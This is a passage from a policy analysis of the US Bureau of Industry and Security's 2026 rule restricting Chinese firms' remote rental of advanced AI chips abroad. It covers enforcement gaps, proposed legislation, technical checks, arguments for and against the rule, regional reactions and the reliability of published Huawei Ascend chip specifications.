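A supplier breaks the rule only if it has "knowledge" of the prohibited use. Chips often pass from Nvidia to a server maker, then to a distributor and an operator, and each company may know only its immediate buyer. The best evidence of knowledge is internal, such as a salesperson's email mentioning a Chinese tenant. BIS's due diligence requirement discourages companies from choosing not to ask about the use, but a supplier that asks and receives a plausible false answer has a good defence.

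Legal time limits also make the restrictions harder to enforce. BIS generally has five years to bring a case, while some Chinese customers have reserved capacity for five to seven years. If the violation occurs when the service starts, as the rule's treatment of new services suggests, the deadline could pass before the contract ends. In February 2026 David Peters, who heads export enforcement at BIS, asked Congress to extend the period to ten years, according to Torres Trade Law's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026).

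### BIS's staff, budget and inspections

BIS had funding for 585 positions in fiscal year 2024, up from 403 in 2013, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Export Controls* (2025). Much of the recent growth went to controls on Russia and to a new office for the security of communications supply chains. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies GAO Says* (2025), Export Enforcement, which investigates violations, gained 76 positions and reached 247, while Export Administration, which handles licensing, gained only one and reached 218. Licence applications under the new rule will go to Export Administration.

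For fiscal year 2026, BIS asked for an extra $132 million, partly to pay for almost 200 more agents and 18 officers abroad. Congress enacted a total budget of $235 million. GAO's figures imply a budget of roughly $190 million to $200 million in 2024, so Congress appears to have granted at most about a third of the increase BIS requested.

The request for fiscal year 2027 is much larger. Torres Trade Law puts it at $450 million and 1,077 positions, with nearly 290 additional enforcement agents and 40 additional export control officers abroad. The new agents alone would outnumber everyone Export Enforcement had in 2024. Congress decides how much of the request BIS gets, and new agents need time to learn the work, so they would help little with the February 2027 deadline for existing rentals.

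GAO also found that BIS had no long-term plan for its workforce and had last carried out bureau-wide planning in 2016. The Commerce Department agreed with GAO's recommendations but told GAO in December 2025 that it did not plan to respond to them further. Officials at other departments said BIS had sometimes removed agreed conditions from licences without consulting them, although BIS said those conditions were redundant or inconsistent with its standard terms. This matters for remote access because BIS will probably rely on conditions when it licenses rentals, for example to limit who may use the chips.

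BIS checks on exported goods mainly through post-shipment verifications, in which an officer visits the recipient to see whether the goods are there and in proper use. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counted 174 such checks in China and Hong Kong in fiscal year 2024, or about one for every 10,000 exports. This ratio makes the problem look worse than it is, because most exports are ordinary goods and BIS selects the riskier shipments for checks.

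The auditors' findings about follow-up are more worrying. Of the 642 checks that BIS opened between 2020 and 2024, 99 were still open in its tracking system, and officers had never carried out 23 of those. The goods in these 23 checks were together worth $1.75 million, less than the price of one rack of Nvidia's GB300s. In the other 76 cases, staff had missed the deadlines for closing the file, and half of the 76 had been open for more than a year. As a result, BIS failed to begin preliminary investigations in five cases and failed to put Chinese parties on its watch list in 13. Managers learned of the backlog from the auditors, because the tracking system sends no reminders. BIS accepted the auditors' two recommendations.

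A month earlier, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's audit of BIS's *Enforcement of Russia and Belarus Export Controls* (2026) had found similar problems, including undocumented procedures and inconsistent follow-up. Poor management at BIS therefore extends beyond its work on China. BIS agreed with four of the audit's six recommendations.

These audits cover physical exports, so an officer visiting a data centre that rents out its chips could find every server in place and learn nothing about who uses them. BIS also has no staff of its own in some countries and relies there on employees of the International Trade Administration, which promotes American exports. In a review of firearms exports, GAO noted that these employees may introduce an American seller to a foreign distributor and later have to inspect that distributor. The same conflict could arise if they had helped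 sell servers to a cloud operator.

### The 2026 review of offshore access

In the summer of 2026, BIS's enforcement arm began reviewing how Chinese AI companies access Nvidia chips abroad. The review began a few days after White House official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of using such chips in Thailand. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reports that staff were listing countries with black markets that supply chips to China and, separately, countries where Chinese firms use chips remotely.

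Compiling the second list was unusual work for investigators, because the rentals were generally lawful. BIS could use it to decide where to look once the law changed, but a list of countries does not identify customers or prove how many chips they use. The administration was also divided. Commerce had shelved several draft rules, including one to restrict sales to Malaysia and Thailand, and it was unclear whether BIS had the power to police cloud contracts. The November rule partly avoids the question of BIS's power by regulating the supply of chips to the data centre instead of the rental contract.

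### Data centres inside the United States

The November rule does not cover chips that stay in the United States, because BIS has no export, reexport or foreign transfer to license. Rogelberg cites an estimate from the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research initiative, that about 13% of China's remote access to American AI chips comes from data centres in the United States. The center attributes most of this to ByteDance, which it expects to be renting the equivalent of about 60,000 of Nvidia's top Blackwell chips from American providers by the end of 2026. If each chip matched a B200, their combined total processing performance (TPP) would be 180 times the threshold that applies abroad.

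The center's estimate ranges from 10,000 to 200,000 chips, or 30 to 600 times the threshold. Even 10,000 chips would be a large rental, but the estimate cannot show how much of the computing power trains Chinese models. Some of the chips may serve TikTok's American business, of which ByteDance still owns 19.9%.

The US government could investigate rentals from American providers more easily than rentals from foreign ones. US courts have jurisdiction over American providers, and Tan notes that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect intelligence from them about foreigners abroad. But BIS lacks the authority to require a licence for these rentals.

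### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would bring remote access to controlled items under US export law, giving BIS the authority to require a licence for the rental itself. Tan explains that the Act would cover data centres abroad and in the United States, and that BIS could seek civil and criminal penalties against providers that broke the rules.

The House passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. An earlier version passed the House in 2024 as part of a package of China legislation but stalled in the Senate. Senators from both parties support the current bill, including the Republican Dave McCormick and the Democrat Ron Wyden, but Asia Times reported in September that it still needed the Senate's approval and the president's signature. On 4 December Nanos and colleagues listed it among the legislation still "on the way".

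McCormick argues that, without the bill, BIS "has no authority to require a license" when a foreign company trains a model remotely. The November rule shows that BIS has more authority than McCormick suggests, at least where it can regulate the delivery or transfer of the chips abroad. The bill would still give BIS a firmer legal basis and close the gap for American data centres. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, unintentionally helped the sponsors' case on 3 December by telling the Senate Banking Committee that there was "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and possessing them.

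Tan points out that the bill would not restrict any rentals until BIS wrote regulations under its new authority, and that the threat of writing them could be useful to the government in negotiations with China. Providers would also have to find out who their customers were and what they were doing, so BIS would face the same problems of evidence.

### Restrictions by Nvidia and its sellers

Nvidia began limiting rentals to Chinese companies before the November rule. On 7 November, *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure to the Chinese market* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the company wanted foreign cloud operators to earn at least 51% of their revenue from customers outside China. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) described the same quota two days later. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese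 firms* (Stan, 2026) instead describes the limit as a refusal to supply operators that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese firms.

A limit on Chinese tenants' share of an operator's chips can give a different result from a limit on their share of its revenue. If they rent 45% of the chips but pay 30% more per chip than other tenants, they provide just over half of the revenue. The operator would then meet a 50% limit based on chips but exceed one based on revenue.

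Neither version matches the legal threshold. An operator with 10,000 B200s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese firms and stay within Nvidia's limit, although their combined TPP would be almost 15 times what the rule permits without a licence. An operator with only 300 B200s, all rented to Chinese firms, would be below the legal threshold but far above Nvidia's limit. The quota reduces operators' dependence on Chinese customers, but operators can't use it to check whether they are complying with the law.

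Stan reports, citing CNBC, that some sellers have gone further than the rule since it took effect, telling operators they will supply no chips if any of the capacity will go to Chinese companies. This policy is much easier to apply than the rule because sellers do not have to calculate TPP or distinguish a language model from a recommender system. But it also blocks rentals that the law allows, and it still relies on operators to name their tenants truthfully.

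Sellers have good reason to be cautious, because losing access to Nvidia's chips could put them out of business, which is far worse than losing one customer's sale. BIS benefits from this caution without employing anyone, but cannot easily adjust how cautious sellers are. For example, a licence would be of little use to an operator if nobody would sell it servers.

The rental market reacted quickly. According to Stan, thousands of B300 chips have gone on sale since 19 November, many of them intended for data centres with Chinese customers. Asian operators are looking for American customers, and B300 rental prices have fallen by about 7% in a month. Nanos and colleagues add that banks have reportedly paused loans for related projects.

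SemiAnalysis, where Nanos and colleagues work, is tracking $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to a summary by AIAIAI.FYI. The total includes both cancelled contracts and postponed ones, which may resume once operators get licences or new customers. It also covers only about two weeks, during which Washington put Megaspeed on the Entity List, so the rule may not have caused all the delays and cancellations. Still, the total is nearly as large as the $13.3 billion of agreements in Megaspeed's internal records, and it suggests that suppliers and lenders take the rule seriously. According to the same summary, SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese developers may move training to China and keep using chips abroad for inference.

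### What technical checks could add

Customer identification, usage reporting and chip location checks could each fill part of the gap in BIS's evidence.

Customer identification rules would require operators to verify a renter's legal name, owners and source of payment, much as banks do for account holders. The Commerce Department proposed such a rule for American cloud providers in January 2024 but has not finalised it. These checks would catch firms that use their own names and make lying riskier for others, but they would do little against a shell company with convincing documents.

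Critics object to the cost and to how much private information operators would collect. Tan suggests starting with companies on the Entity List and their affiliates, and auditing other customers only when they exceed a set amount of computing power. The costs support this approach. The 334 B200s needed to exceed the rule's threshold would cost $8.8 million a year at about $3 per chip per hour, roughly what Tencent would pay under a three-year contract. A $50,000 investigation would add about 0.6% to the first year's bill. The operator would still have to ask smaller customers some basic questions, since several accounts might belong to one company.

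Tan also worries that higher costs could lead foreign operators to switch to Chinese chips. But he notes that Chinese suppliers have few AI chips to export now, so operators would find it hard to switch soon.

Operators could show the scale of use by reporting how many chips each large customer used, for how long, and whether the chips worked as one cluster. If every operator reported to the same body, that body could also add up a developer's use across several providers. The reports would not reveal what a model was for, and a dishonest operator could attribute a Chinese customer's chips to someone else.

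Even totals can be commercially sensitive, because competitors may infer from a sudden increase that a company is training a new model. Foreign operators may also object to sending customers' details to Washington, and local confidentiality laws may forbid it. An independent auditor could reduce both problems by examining the records and telling BIS only whether Chinese-headquartered customers exceeded the threshold. BIS would have to trust the auditor, and customers would pay for the audit.

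A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. A trusted server sends a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometres away for each millisecond the round trip takes. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within five milliseconds, it is within 500 kilometres and cannot be in mainland China, provided its key is secure. A slow answer does not show that the chip is far away, because a busy network can cause the same delay. A chip that does not answer may be in China, but it may also be broken or switched off.

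The Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026, aims to stop the smuggling and diversion of advanced chips. The version introduced in 2025 would have required location checks. Buyers may worry that a chip that can report its location could also leak data or let someone disable it remotely. A simple timing check need not do either, since the chip only signs a random number, but buyers would want independent experts to inspect the code. Adding location checks to chips already in use could also be expensive or impossible.

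Location checks are the least useful of the three for remote access, because a chip in Malaysia shows the same location whether its user is in Kuala Lumpur or Beijing. The checks could still help investigators test what an operator says about its business. Suppose an operator has imported 2,000 chips and reports renting 700 to a Chinese developer and 1,300 to Japanese companies. Location checks could confirm that all 2,000 are still at the site, and an auditor could ask the Japanese companies whether they really use 1,300. If they use only 500, the operator has to explain who is using the other 800.

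## The arguments for and against restricting rentals

A restriction that is hard to enforce can still be worth having if partial enforcement does enough good. Tan, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, set out both sides of the debate over rentals in May 2026, six months before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted them. The case for restriction rests on four premises:

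1. What matters for AI is the use of computing power, not possession of the chips.
2. Rented chips supply nearly the same computing power as chips a company owns.
3. That computing power advances China's military or strategic capability.
4. Cutting it off slows China more than it costs the United States.

If all four are true, the United States has a strong reason to restrict rentals. Representative Michael Lawler, who sponsored the Remote Access Security Act, has called cloud rentals the "weakest link" in US export controls. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the November rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) as proof that America was "serious about closing dangerous export control loopholes".

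Supporters often argue more simply that it is inconsistent to ban the sale of a chip but allow its use over a network. This shows only that Washington should treat sales and rentals alike. Someone who thinks the chip controls were a mistake could agree and conclude that Washington should allow both. US policy on sales is also less strict than the argument implies, because BIS has considered H200 sales to China case by case since January 2026.

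### Premise 1: use matters, not possession

Hardly anyone disputes that remote access to chips is enough for commercial AI. A developer wants a trained model and a way to run it, and can get both without physical access to a server. The exception usually cited is a weapon that has to carry its own chip.

Secret work is another exception, because a military that trained a targeting system on a foreign company's servers would have to trust the operator and the local government with its programs and data. China's armed forces therefore have a stronger reason than Alibaba to own their chips, and Nvidia products appear in Chinese military procurement records. Restricting rentals mainly affects commercial developers, and affects the military mostly through the models those developers produce.

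### Premise 2: rented chips are nearly as good

Jensen Huang of Nvidia more or less conceded this premise in his Senate testimony in December. But even if a rented chip is as useful to the customer as one already in China, Washington can have the rented chip monitored or switched off, which it cannot do with the chip in China.

The Megaspeed case shows that cutting off a customer's access can work. Within days of Megaspeed's blacklisting in November, a data-centre owner had dropped the company's Malaysian subsidiary. But a cut-off is too late if the customer has already trained a model and copied it home. It also works best without warning. In November, once Chinese companies expected restrictions, they hurried to reserve more capacity.

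Tan suggests that allowing rentals might help US agencies learn what Chinese developers can do, because US surveillance law permits the agencies to collect information about foreigners abroad from American cloud providers. He leaves open whether this benefit would outweigh the security risks. The information is less valuable because many Chinese developers publish their models, so anyone can already test them, and because a customer that rents whole servers can hide much of what it does.

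The intelligence argument is also a poor defence of the rentals that BIS restricted, because most of the known ones were with Asian operators and the surveillance power Tan describes applies to American providers. If the aim is to watch Chinese developers, Washington should want them to rent from American companies. *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), by Rhodium Group, a research firm that specialises in China, explores such a policy, in which President Trump sends Chinese demand for remote computing through the largest American cloud companies.

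### Premise 3: the computing power has military or strategic value

Supporters of restrictions point out that the Pentagon uses the same chips in projects on automated targeting. This shows that the chips can be used for such work, but it is not evidence of how Chinese customers use the ones they rent. Public accounts of the INF Tech, Tencent and Alibaba rentals do not connect the chips to any particular weapon. Some state-linked Chinese bodies have sought access through foreign clouds, but that does not show that they got it or used it for military work.

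One objection to restricting rentals is that many of the workloads are commercial. INF Tech was building systems for finance and science, and Alibaba and ByteDance use much of their computing to choose which products and videos to show people. The November rule partly addresses this objection by exempting recommender systems.

The objection is weaker for general language models, because a model that summarises customer complaints can also summarise intercepted messages. If the developer publishes the weights, the military can download them and does not need to rent chips itself. The rented chips' contribution to military capability depends on how much better that model is than one trained on the chips available inside China. If the difference is small, they have added little, however large the rental was.

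Another objection is that individual rentals are small compared with the largest training runs. Tan makes this point about INF Tech, but Tencent's and Alibaba's agreements were much larger. Small rentals also add up when customers use them to run finished models or test ideas, because those jobs do not need one large cluster.

The objection is stronger against the level of the threshold than against restricting rentals at all. Tan suggests that BIS could examine only clusters large enough to train a leading model. BIS instead set the threshold at 334 of Nvidia's B200 chips, so it covers many rentals too small to train such a model in any reasonable time.

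Some supporters define "strategic" more broadly. According to Tan, they argue that Chinese companies could use American chips to match American models sooner and perhaps more cheaply, and so take customers from the companies that spent billions developing those models. This is a reason to protect American AI companies from competition, and it would apply even if the Chinese military had no interest in AI.

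### Premise 4: China loses more than the United States

Rhodium Group compares a "transactional" policy, which sends Chinese customers to American clouds, with a strict policy that enforces limits on remote access, acts against smuggling and ends H200 sales. It estimates that in 2027 the US would have 6 times the computing power available to Chinese firms under the transactional policy, and 12 times under the strict one. If the US total were the same in both cases, Chinese firms would have half as much computing power under the strict policy.

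The estimates for 2030 depend heavily on how many chips China can make itself:

| Policy | US advantage in 2030 if China's chip production grows slowly | US advantage in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict | 17 times | 5 times |

These figures are scenarios and do not isolate the effect of rentals, because the strict policy includes two other measures. Neither policy leaves offshore rentals as they were before November. Rhodium considers it necessary to close the unregulated routes under both policies.

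A common objection is that tighter controls would push China to make its own chips faster. Jensen Huang holds this view, according to Rhodium, and Tan lists it among the arguments against restriction. The table also shows how much the value of the strict policy depends on whether this is true. Suppose China's chip production would grow slowly under the transactional policy, but the strict policy provoked enough investment to make it grow quickly. The US advantage in 2030 would then be 5 times under either policy, and the strict one would have gained nothing by that point. If production would grow at the same rate under both, the strict policy would widen the US advantage considerably.

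Supporters can reply that an extra American restriction may change China's plans very little, because Beijing is already doing what it can. It had been pushing companies towards domestic chips for years before the November rule, and it responded to the offer of H200s without enthusiasm. In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, a report for the Washington think tank CSIS, Wessner (2026) takes a middle position on chip controls in general. He thinks they can delay China but cannot secure a lasting American lead, and would combine narrow restrictions with sustained investment in American innovation.

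Nvidia argues that broad access keeps foreign developers dependent on American technology, but recent purchases in China give some reason to doubt this. *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (Patrick, 2026) reports that Huawei put the first Ascend 950 chip on sale in China in March 2026, and that its buyers include Alibaba and ByteDance. Offshore rentals were still lawful then, and access to rented Nvidia chips did not stop these companies from buying Huawei's, although they might have bought more without that access. Nvidia also has an obvious commercial interest in arguing for broad access, as American AI developers do in arguing against it.

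### Whether customers and host countries will turn to Huawei

If using American chips requires foreign operators to investigate every customer, some may prefer Chinese ones. Tan adds that a country that switches to Chinese chips may also adopt Chinese technical standards and rules on data. He cites a forecast that Southeast Asia's market for leased data-centre space will grow 42% faster than the rest of the world's over the next five to seven years, so the long-term stakes could be large.

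TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) reports that Huawei Cloud began renting Ascend 950 clusters to customers outside China on 30 November 2026, two months after it began doing so in China. Huawei says the service can sustain a training run for 40 days and recover from a fault within ten minutes. Huawei had announced the timetable in September, so the November rule did not cause the launch.

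The scale of Huawei's AI chip exports appears modest so far. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026), a Russian report based on the South China Morning Post, describes a 1 billion yuan ($150 million) cluster that Huawei and several partners built for foreign customers. Tencent agreed to pay eight times as much for its Nvidia rental in Japan. In June, the head of Huawei Cloud in Latin America told Patrick that the Ascend 950 was "still in the early stages" of deployment in China itself, and gave no date for bringing it to his region.

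The cluster ServerNews describes is in southern China, so its customers will use it remotely, much as Chinese companies have used Nvidia chips in Malaysia. This could win customers for Huawei, but it would not help a Malaysian operator fill an empty data centre. To replace lost Nvidia servers, that operator would need Huawei to export chips, and Tan reports a severe shortage of Chinese chips for export. BIS has also warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips may breach US rules.

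IT Reseller's *Huawei soll seine KI-Cluster nun weltweit vermieten* (2026), a Swiss trade report, describes strong demand in Southeast Asia and the United Arab Emirates, even though Huawei's Ascend 950 is less powerful than Nvidia's current chips. It cites no orders or sales figures. It also mentions speculation that Russia, which cannot buy American AI chips, might benefit.

### How Malaysia and Singapore reacted

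Malaysia has the most to lose. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, or 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion). Teoh (2026) reported on 13 November, in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, that bankers said about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stopped. This was three days before BIS released the rule, so the Megaspeed scandal and the fear of restrictions had already halted some deals. An unnamed former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that up to half of Southeast Asia's contracted future capacity "may not happen", but this is one person's guess.

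The Malaysian government has mostly complied. Two days after the rule's release, trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani said operators should follow it (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). He also asked Washington to clarify the rule and planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects once it had done so, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026).

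On 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said he would accept US conditions on American companies in Malaysia, but would not stop companies from China or elsewhere from investing there and making chips for their own markets (The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026)). The condition he described, that American firms may export the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States, is not part of the November rule, so his remarks give little indication of whether Malaysia would resist the restriction on rentals. Five days later he called the situation quite worrying but under control, and two ministers were to assess the impact (Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026)).

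Singapore is less exposed than its trade figures suggest. It accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue in 2025, but only 1% of the chips were for use there, because most sales recorded in Singapore go straight to other countries. *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Lawrence Wong called the effect on that trade manageable. He said Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls but would help US officials carry out checks and act against companies that used Singapore to get around the controls.

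Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, wants "trusted access" to American chips for legitimate businesses (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). Ng also reports a complaint from the country's home affairs ministry that the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help its investigations. Such friction matters in practice because BIS needs local help to inspect data centres.

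Neither government's published response threatens a switch to Chinese chips, but both governments have reasons to stay on good terms with Washington. In the period Mustaffa describes, the United States was Malaysia's largest foreign investor, investing about 60 billion ringgit compared with China's 38 billion. A few weeks of cautious statements cannot show what operators will buy when they next replace their servers.

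### Retaliation and lost leverage

China's Commerce Ministry responded the day after BIS released the rule. It accused the United States of abusing export controls and promised countermeasures if Washington "insist[s] on going its own way", according to *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) points out that the ministry did not specify the countermeasures.

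China has retaliated severely before. Its restrictions on rare earth exports in 2025, which were also partly a response to US tariffs, led to the truce in which BIS suspended its controls on subsidiaries of blacklisted firms. Tan notes that China makes 93% of the world's magnets, which American defence companies need. But its retaliation is not always so severe. In August 2026 it responded to other US measures by tightening controls on exports of drone parts to the United States and penalising several American organisations. China described these steps as "generally restrained" in Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026). Retaliation could therefore cause anything from an inconvenience to a shortage in the American defence industry.

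The leverage argument is about when to restrict rentals. Tan compares rental controls to a lever that Washington can pull only once. Acting early would give Chinese companies time to find substitutes, whereas waiting would let Washington cut off a large part of China's computing power at a more dangerous moment.

Supporters reply that this leverage was already weakening as Chinese chips improved. They also argue that closing the rental route strengthens other bargaining tools, because a licence to buy an H200 is worth more to a Chinese company that cannot rent something better. The 2025 episode also suggests that Washington can trade a restriction away after imposing it, though it cannot easily restore Chinese companies' willingness to depend on foreign data centres. Now that BIS has acted, the argument is mainly about how generously it should grant licences.

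### Disagreements about facts, risk and values

Better information could settle some of these disputes, at least in principle:

| Disagreement | Kind | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| How much rented computing power trains general-purpose models | Fact | Operators' usage records |
| Whether host countries switch to Chinese chips | Fact | Server sales in Southeast Asia |
| Whether restriction speeds up Chinese chipmaking | Fact, but hard to isolate | Production compared with plans made before the rule |
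| What US agencies learn from Chinese cloud customers | Fact, but secret | Classified assessments |
| How much retaliation to risk for a wider lead | Risk and values | None that would settle it |
| Whether slowing China's civilian AI is a cost or a goal | Values | None |
| Whether Washington should regulate data centres in other countries | Values | None |

The largest disagreement about risk concerns recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to help build the next generation of AI. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and many supporters of tight controls think the United States has limited time to use its lead in computing power, and could lose that lead if it delays tightening controls. Jensen Huang and others see self-improvement as another step in AI's ordinary development. If they are right, delaying Chinese developers by a year matters much less.

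Anthropic also argues for restriction on the grounds that, if self-improving AI is dangerous enough for the United States to slow its own developers, it can safely do so only if China slows down too. This argument won't persuade people who doubt the danger, but those who take it seriously may accept a high economic cost even if the chance of a decisive lead is small.

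## What Huawei and other Chinese makers disclose about their chips

Huawei's Ascend chips are the main domestic alternative to rented Nvidia chips. The company publishes a fair amount about them, including the speed and memory of the latest generation, but very little about who manufactures them or how.

### What a full specification contains

A full specification would give a chip's dense peak speed in each number format, the size and speed of its memory, the speed of its links to other chips and its power draw, which are the figures customers mostly need. It would also name the foundry and manufacturing process and give the number and area of the dies, which outsiders need to estimate how many chips a factory can produce.

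| Item | 910B | 910C | 950PR | 950DT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed | Huawei, by version | Huawei, mostly for whole systems | Huawei, by format and version | Huawei, by format and version |
| Memory size | Analysts: 64 GB | Huawei engineers: 128 GB | Huawei: 112 or 128 GB | Huawei: 96 or 144 GB |
| Memory speed (TB a second) | Inferred: 1.6 | Huawei engineers: 3.2 | Huawei: 1.4 or 1.6 | Huawei: 4 |
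| Link speed, both directions (TB a second) | Inferred: 0.4 | Huawei engineers: 0.8 | Huawei: up to 2 | Huawei: up to 2 |
| Power | No firm figure | No firm figure | Huawei: under 600 W for a card | Huawei: whole servers only |
| Foundry | Analysts: SMIC | Analysts: TSMC and SMIC | Analysts: SMIC | Analysts: SMIC |
| Logic dies | Inferred: one of about 665 mm² | Analysts: two of about 665 mm² | Huawei: two; analysts: about 400 mm² each | Same as the 950PR |
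| Memory maker | Unknown | Teardown: Samsung or SK Hynix | Unknown, possibly CXMT | Unknown, probably CXMT and others |

According to TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025), the 910C combines two 910B chips in one package, so the inferred figures for the 910B are half those of the 910C.

Sources disagree most about manufacturing. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who keeps public notes on the Ascend line, writes that SMIC makes the 910C's logic dies, but Epoch AI cites a teardown that found dies from TSMC. Both could be right if Huawei used its stock of TSMC dies alongside new ones from SMIC.

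Even published specifications can be unclear. Huawei describes the 950PR's memory as a low-cost form of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but Epoch AI thinks it is probably closer to LPDDR, a cheaper and slower type common in phones and laptops. The chip's memory is only half as fast as the 910C's, and a purported photograph shows the memory modules too far from the logic dies for HBM. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Ascend roadmap backed by in-house HBM* noted that Huawei had not disclosed how it makes the memory.

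### Which sources to trust

Product pages and manuals are the most reliable sources for what Huawei sells, because customers use them to choose hardware and write software. The manuals can be very detailed. Huawei's *NPU Architecture Version 351x* specifies which data paths inside a core the company has added or removed. Product pages, however, give theoretical speeds. Huawei allows for a deviation of less than 1% in tests of its Atlas 650E server, but this refers to the theoretical peak, not the speed of a real training job.

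Huawei has also published a white paper in Chinese on the 950, which Lockwood summarises. The white paper gives the core counts and lists several versions of the chip, details that were not in the keynote speech announcing it.

Keynotes and slides are better evidence of Huawei's plans than of its products. They give round numbers, usually for the best version of a product, and can contain mistakes. Huawei's *AI Full Stack Redefined* (2026), a slide deck for a foreign audience, lists 256 terabytes of "on-chip memory" for one of its large systems. Huawei's product page for the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, a system of up to 1,024 linked chips, uses the 256-terabyte figure for the memory space the chips can address together. At 96 GB each, 1,024 chips hold only about 98 terabytes. The slide deck also includes a chip roadmap with dates but no peak speeds.

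Papers by Huawei engineers usually give more precise figures than speeches, although the engineers choose what to test and how. Teardowns, in which a firm such as TechInsights opens a chip and examines the dies, are the best evidence on what Huawei leaves out. But a teardown covers only one or a few samples, and Huawei may change suppliers between batches. Analysts estimate the rest, and their figures depend on the assumptions they make.

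News reports can introduce their own errors, as in coverage of a September 2026 keynote by Huawei's rotating chairman, David Wang. 董 (2026), in *华为全联接大会*, reported that Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 systems based on the 950. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) applies the figure to 910C systems and says only that 950 systems had entered commercial use. 杨 (2026), in *2026华为全联接大会*, gives 1,000 as the total for all Ascend systems. The last two accounts are consistent with each other, and the first probably merges the deployment figure with the statement about the 950. The discrepancy affects any estimate of the number of 950s based on this figure.

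Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* (2026), citing Huawei, reports that the card is 2.87 times as fast as Nvidia's H20 at 4 bits. But the H20 has no hardware for 4-bit arithmetic. The comparison was probably between the two chips' 16-bit speeds, since 425 divided by 148 is 2.87.

The weakest sources are guesses and unsigned tables. The investor newsletter Convequity guessed in *Huawei Ascend AI Chip Roadmap & System level performance data* that the 950PR had a single compute die, but the white paper describes two. EvoKernel's *昇腾 950* lists a 4-bit speed of 4,500 trillion operations a second and labels it a vendor claim, but that is more than twice the highest figure Huawei gives.

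### The 910C's peak speed

Published figures for the 910C's peak 16-bit speed range from about 750 to 800 trillion operations a second. A 2025 paper by Huawei engineers on the CloudMatrix384, a system of 384 linked 910Cs, gives 376 trillion per die, or 752 trillion for the two-die package. Xu said in 2025 that a 384-chip system delivers "up to 300" petaflops, or 781 trillion per chip. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* gives 800 trillion.

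Rounding probably explains most of the difference. At 752 trillion each, 384 chips would deliver 289 petaflops, which a speaker might round to 300. Dividing 300 petaflops by 384 gives 781 trillion, which a journalist could round to 800. Huawei could also have used faster and slower versions of the chip in different systems, but these sources don't require that explanation.

A spread of 6% is small compared with the error of mistaking one die's speed for the whole package's, which would halve the chip's apparent speed. Link speeds can be misread in a similar way. The paper gives 196 gigabytes a second per die in one direction, according to Epoch AI, or 392 for the package. Tom's Hardware lists 784, which counts both directions.

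### One name, several chips

The name "Ascend 910" has referred to quite different products. TSMC made the original 910 from 2019. The 910B is a redesign that SMIC manufactures in China, and the 910C combines two logic dies in one package. In its April 2026 slides, Huawei uses the plain name "Ascend 910" for the chip it launched in early 2025, which others call the 910C.

The name "910B" covers several chips with different peak speeds, so a news report that mentions a 910B could be referring to any of them. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, compared versions using Huawei's documents for the chips and for more than 20 servers. All the versions have fewer active cores than the original 910. CSET thought the likely reason was limited production capacity or low yield, meaning that too small a share of the chips on each wafer work.

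CSET also found that about a quarter of the 910B's claimed gain over the original 910 seemed to come from a change in how Huawei calculates peak speed. The original calculation is easy to reproduce. According to TechInsights, the 910 has 32 cores, each with 4,096 units that perform one 16-bit multiply-accumulate per cycle, and runs at a billion cycles a second. Counting each multiply-accumulate as two operations gives 262 trillion operations a second.

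The 950's figures include more than matrix arithmetic. Each core has a "Cube" unit for matrix arithmetic and two "Vector" units for simpler operations, and Lockwood notes that the white paper adds their speeds together. For the 32-core version, the total is 486 trillion operations a second at 16 bits and 919 trillion at 8 bits. The Cube units work twice as fast at 8 bits, so if the Vector units run at the same speed at both precisions, the Cube units account for 433 trillion of the 16-bit figure and the Vector units for 53 trillion. The combined 16-bit figure is then about 12% higher than the speed of the Cube units alone.

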